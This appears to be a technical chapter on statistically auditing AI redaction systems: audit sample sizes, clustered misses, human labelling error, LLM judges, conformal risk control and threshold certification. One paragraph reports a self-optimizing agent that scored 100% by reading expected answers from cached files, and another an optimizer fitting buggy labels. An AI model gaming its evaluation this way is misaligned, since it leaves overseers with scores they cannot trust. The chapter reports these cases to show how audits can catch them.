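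Sampling only the visible text still requires checking many items. Suppose a redactor leaves 82,800 items visible, and the auditor wants to show that fewer than 10 of them are sensitive, which would be a miss rate below 0.1% in the example. If there were 10, a random sample would have to cover about 21,400 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do much better. Any valid audit that can reliably certify fewer than m misses when there are none has to inspect on the order of N/m visible items, where N is the number left visible.

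If the target is a miss rate, the audit needs a smaller share of the visible items as the release grows. In a batch 100 times as large, a miss rate of 0.1% is 1,000 misses, and a sample of about 24,800 visible items would be enough. But to show that the larger release exposes fewer than 10 people, auditors would still have to read about a quarter of the visible text, or more than 2 million items.

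Lawyers have met this problem in document review, where they call the false omission rate "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. That margin is far too wide for Redactor A, whose false omission rate is 0.11%. Even if a sample of 2,399 of its visible items contained no misses, the upper bound on the rate would be about 0.125%, so the batch could still contain as many as 110 exposed items.

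### Misses that cluster

The calculation for 3,000 items assumes that they are independent, but misses tend to cluster within documents. A redactor that misclassifies a surname as a place name may leave it visible throughout a letter. If the sample consists of 60 letters with 50 sensitive items each, and the redactor gets either every item in a letter right or every item wrong, the auditor has only 60 independent observations. Finding no misses then shows only that the redactor fails on fewer than about 5% of letters.

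Most cases are less extreme. If each document contributes k items and the correlation between errors in the same document is ρ, the usual correction divides the sample size by

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

With 50 items per letter and a correlation of 0.1 between items in the same letter, 3,000 items give about as much information as 500 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. Taking a few items from each of many documents avoids most of this loss.

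A low average miss rate can also hide a kind of item that the redactor always misses. If names like "Jordan" make up one in 2,000 sensitive items, a redactor could expose every one of them and still have a miss rate of 0.05%. To put an upper limit on the miss rate for such names, an auditor has to sample them separately, and needs the 3,000 items for each kind of item tested this way.

### Sensitive items that people miss

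Outside labels also contain misses. Neamatullah and colleagues found that one person redacting medical notes caught 81% of the sensitive items on average, and two people who reached a consensus caught 94%. Their own software caught an estimated 94% of those in new notes. For their reference labels, they combined the work of three clinicians with the output of a deliberately sensitive algorithm, and had an adjudicator settle disagreements.

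Agreement between labellers is a poor measure of how many sensitive words they miss, because most words are plainly harmless. In *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, a study of another program for medical notes, the first and second annotators agreed on more than 99.99% of tokens. But the second annotator still found an average of 39 more sensitive tokens per 500 notes, and reversed 21 of the first annotator's decisions to mark a token as sensitive.

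If readers notice a random 81% of the redactor's misses, the audit needs about 3,700 sensitive items instead of 3,000. But the names that a redactor misses are probably harder than average for people to spot too, so readers will probably notice fewer. It may help to show them the document without the redactor's masks, so that its decisions don't influence theirs.

As a rough check, an auditor could plant 200 invented names in the documents and count how many the readers find. The same method can test the redactor itself, since the auditor knows every correct answer and can produce thousands of letters in which Jordan is a person. The result applies only to the kinds of leak that someone thought to plant, and invented names may be easier to spot than real ones.

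A different kind of planted item can reveal cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems that rewrote their own prompts to score better on contract review and code assessment. On one set of 47 contract cases, the agent scored 100% because it had found the expected answers in cached files. In a sealed environment, it scored 68.1%. The perfect score revealed the cheating because one case was impossible to pass honestly. Its expected answer mistakenly marked an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. For redaction, the answer key could mark a few random harmless words as sensitive. A redactor that masks exactly those words has probably seen the key.

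Wahi also reports a bug in the software that loaded the human labels. When a particular phrase was absent from a record, the software marked the clause as compliant, even if the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. The optimizer then deleted correct tax rules from the prompt to match these labels. Software that loads redaction labels should never treat a missing label as "harmless".

### Saving labels with a judge

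A judge can read far more documents than people can, so several methods use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of judge verdicts. In **prediction-powered inference**, the estimate of the leak rate is

(judge's rate on documents that only it has read) + (human rate − judge's rate on documents that both have read)

Suppose people find leaks in 1% of 2,000 documents and the judge finds leaks in 0.25% of them. If the judge flags 0.21% of another 98,000 documents, the estimated leak rate for those documents is 0.21% plus the 0.75-point difference, or 0.96%. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, even if the judge consistently misses certain kinds of leaks, because people measure the bias directly. Unlike the earlier correction for lenient judges, it doesn't assume that a judge is equally lenient towards every model.

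How many labels this saves depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method of this kind can make n labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

however many documents the judge reads. The next table applies their formula to three invented judges and a redactor that leaks in 1% of its documents.

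| Leaks detected | Clean documents wrongly rejected | Verdicts that match the truth | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 19% |
| 21% | 0% | 99.2% | 79% |
| 21% | 1% | 98.2% | 97% |

The last judge is correct on 98.2% of the documents but saves only 3% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can have almost any level of agreement and still save no labels.

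Their main result is that if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's outputs, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. On the knowledge test MMLU and the chatbot test MT-Bench, the possible saving was less than half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat, but it still didn't exceed half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

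A self-judge can avoid this limit only if checking is much easier than redacting. Checking may be that much easier for names the redactor skipped by accident, but not for names it misunderstood.

### Certifying a low leak rate

Estimating a leak rate is different from proving that it is below a limit, and a judge can make the proof harder. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use human labels to estimate how often a judge flags bad outputs (d) and good ones (w). They then translate a limit α on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate at which the judge flags outputs:

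α′ = w + (d − w) × α

The test lowers this limit further to allow for uncertainty in d and w, and certifies the model only if the judge's rate is below the lowered limit. This keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe model low. Feng and colleagues also work out which judges make the test more or less powerful than one using human labels alone.

When leaks are rare, a poor judge falls well inside the weaker group. With the last judge in the table and a limit of 0.1%, a redactor exactly at the limit would have 1.02% of its documents flagged, and one that never leaks would have 1%. The test has to detect this difference of 0.02 percentage points, but 3,000 labelled documents leave an uncertainty of about 0.18 points in w alone. Even if d were known exactly, a redactor with no leaks would pass only about 6% of the time. If the same 3,000 labels were used without the judge, that redactor would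 always pass.

### Calibrating a judge for each new policy

Judges seem much better at ranking systems. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a curve that predicts trusted labels from a judge's scores, using labels for a small share of the outputs and an optional correction for length. They compared five chatbot configurations on 4,961 prompts. With trusted labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost. But the trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method recovers human judgments. One configuration was deliberately unhelpful, which presumably made some of the comparisons easy.

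In 50 repetitions in the same study, the 95% confidence intervals calculated from raw judge scores never contained the true value. When the calculation included the calibration and its uncertainty, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

Calibration from one policy may not suit another, so Landesberg and Narayan use a small labelled sample from each new policy to test whether the average difference between the true label and the calibrated score is zero. Three of the other configurations passed, but the unhelpful one was 0.31 worse than its calibrated scores implied. When a policy fails the test, the method gives no estimate of its quality.

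Self-reward needs this check because every update produces a new policy. But a small sample that can detect a shift of 0.31 would be too small to detect a doubling of rare misses. If 1% of documents leak, 250 labelled documents contain two or three leaks on average, and finding five would not be unusual even if the rate had not changed.

### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Labels can also set the masking threshold. The earlier threshold came from the cost ratio and relied on accurate probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that starts from the highest acceptable miss rate and works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. For redaction, the steps would be as follows.

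1. Fix the redactor, and have people label every sensitive item in n documents that played no part in its training.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate the share of each document's sensitive items that the redactor would leave visible.
3. Add up these shares over all n documents, add 1, and divide by n + 1.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which the result, at that threshold and every lower one, is no more than the target α.
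5. Use this threshold on new documents.

The extra 1 accounts for the worst case in the next document, where every sensitive item is left visible. The method guarantees that the expected share of sensitive items left visible in that document is at most α. For α = 0.1%, it needs at least 999 labelled documents, and with exactly 999, none of them can have a miss. With 4,999 documents, the shares left visible can add up to at most 4, which would happen if 80 documents each exposed one of 20 sensitive items.

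The guarantee holds on average over many calibrations, so a particular threshold can still be too permissive. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to outline growths in medical images with a target miss rate of 10%, the actual rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the target. The guarantee also gives every miss in a document equal weight, although a developer could give an exposed name more weight than an exposed employer.

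The method requires that masking more items never increases the loss. The miss rate meets this condition, but the false omission rate doesn't, because masking a group of mostly harmless items can leave a higher proportion of sensitive items among those still unmasked. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such cases.

The guarantee also requires new documents to resemble the labelled ones, so thresholds set on business letters offer no guarantee for police interviews. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a limit on how much such a change can raise the miss rate, but that limit grows quickly. If each of 1,000 labelled documents comes from a distribution that differs from the new one by 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the guaranteed limit on the miss rate can rise by 10 percentage points.

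### Risk-budgeted decisions

A developer who sets the threshold only once may want a guarantee about that threshold. In October 2026, Messoudi and Mansar tested a method that provides one (*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*). Like the Jev judge described earlier, System One models return only a score. The researchers used the scores to allow or block prompts and to keep or discard search results, with a cap on the false omission rate.

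The Learn Then Test method orders the candidate thresholds in advance, from cautious to permissive. At each threshold, it counts the labelled items that the system would let through and how many of those are harmful. It then calculates the chance of finding so few harmful ones if the true rate were at the cap. If the chance is 10% or less, the threshold passes and the method tries the next one. It stops at the first failure and uses the most permissive threshold that passed. If none passed, the system blocks everything or, in redaction, masks everything.

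The researchers compared this with two simpler rules on six datasets, with caps from 5% to 50%.

| Rule | Settings in which the test rate exceeded the cap |
|---|---|
| Treat the score as a true probability | 105 of 250 (42.0%) |
| Use the best threshold on the labelled sample | 108 of 209 (51.7%) |
| Learn Then Test | 12 of 153 (7.8%) |

Choosing the best threshold on the sample fails so often because it leaves no margin for chance. Treating scores as probabilities produced the worst failure, a miss rate 73 percentage points above a 5% cap. That approach could also be too cautious. On one moderation dataset with a 15% cap, using Jev's raw scores this way let through 68.7% of harmless prompts, while Learn Then Test let through 96.8% and stayed under the cap.

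The drawback was that, with a 5% cap, Learn Then Test certified a threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations of model and dataset. Redaction would need far stricter caps. In the invented batch, a redactor that masks nothing already meets a 10% cap on the false omission rate, and a miss rate of 0.1% corresponds to a cap of about 0.012%. Certifying a cap that low at the researchers' 10% error level would take about 19,000 labelled visible items without a single miss, but their labelled samples contained between 250 and 1,051 items.

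### Training after calibration

Both guarantees apply to a fixed redactor, so they don't carry over to the version produced by another round of self-reward. That round changes the redactor's probabilities, so a threshold that used to mask "Jordan" may now leave the name visible in the same document. The redactor may also have become more likely to make errors that its judge accepts.

Masking makes labels easier to reuse than rewriting does. Labels that mark the sensitive items in the original documents stay correct whatever the redactor masks, so a developer can run the new version on the same documents and calculate a new threshold. Each rewritten text needs a new judgment of what a reader could infer from it. Even with masking, the developer can reuse the labels only if they did not influence the new version through training, prompt changes or the choice of which version to keep.

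Tuning a judge on a small labelled set can greatly overstate how well it agrees with human labels. Wahi adjusted the prompt for a judge of code quality until its scores exactly matched human scores for 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched only 51.9%. If the 15 were part of the 54, the judge matched the human scores for about 41% of the other 39.

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. The 80% result came from only 15 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 52% to 96%. People labelled only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them labelled the other 39, so part of the drop may reflect disagreement with that model instead of with people. Whatever caused the drop, the 80% result did not justify trusting the judge on new code.

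As a remedy, Wahi split the cases once, before optimization, and gave the components that rewrite the prompt no information about the held-out cases. In the largest set, scores rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 on the 19 held out, which suggests a real improvement.

Repeated audits make a lucky pass more likely, even with new labels each time. A redactor with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the audit of 3,000 items by luck. If a developer audits up to 20 such versions and releases the first to pass, the chance that one passes is 64%. The developer should therefore choose the version to release before anyone sees the audit labels, or make the audit stricter to account for the number of attempts.
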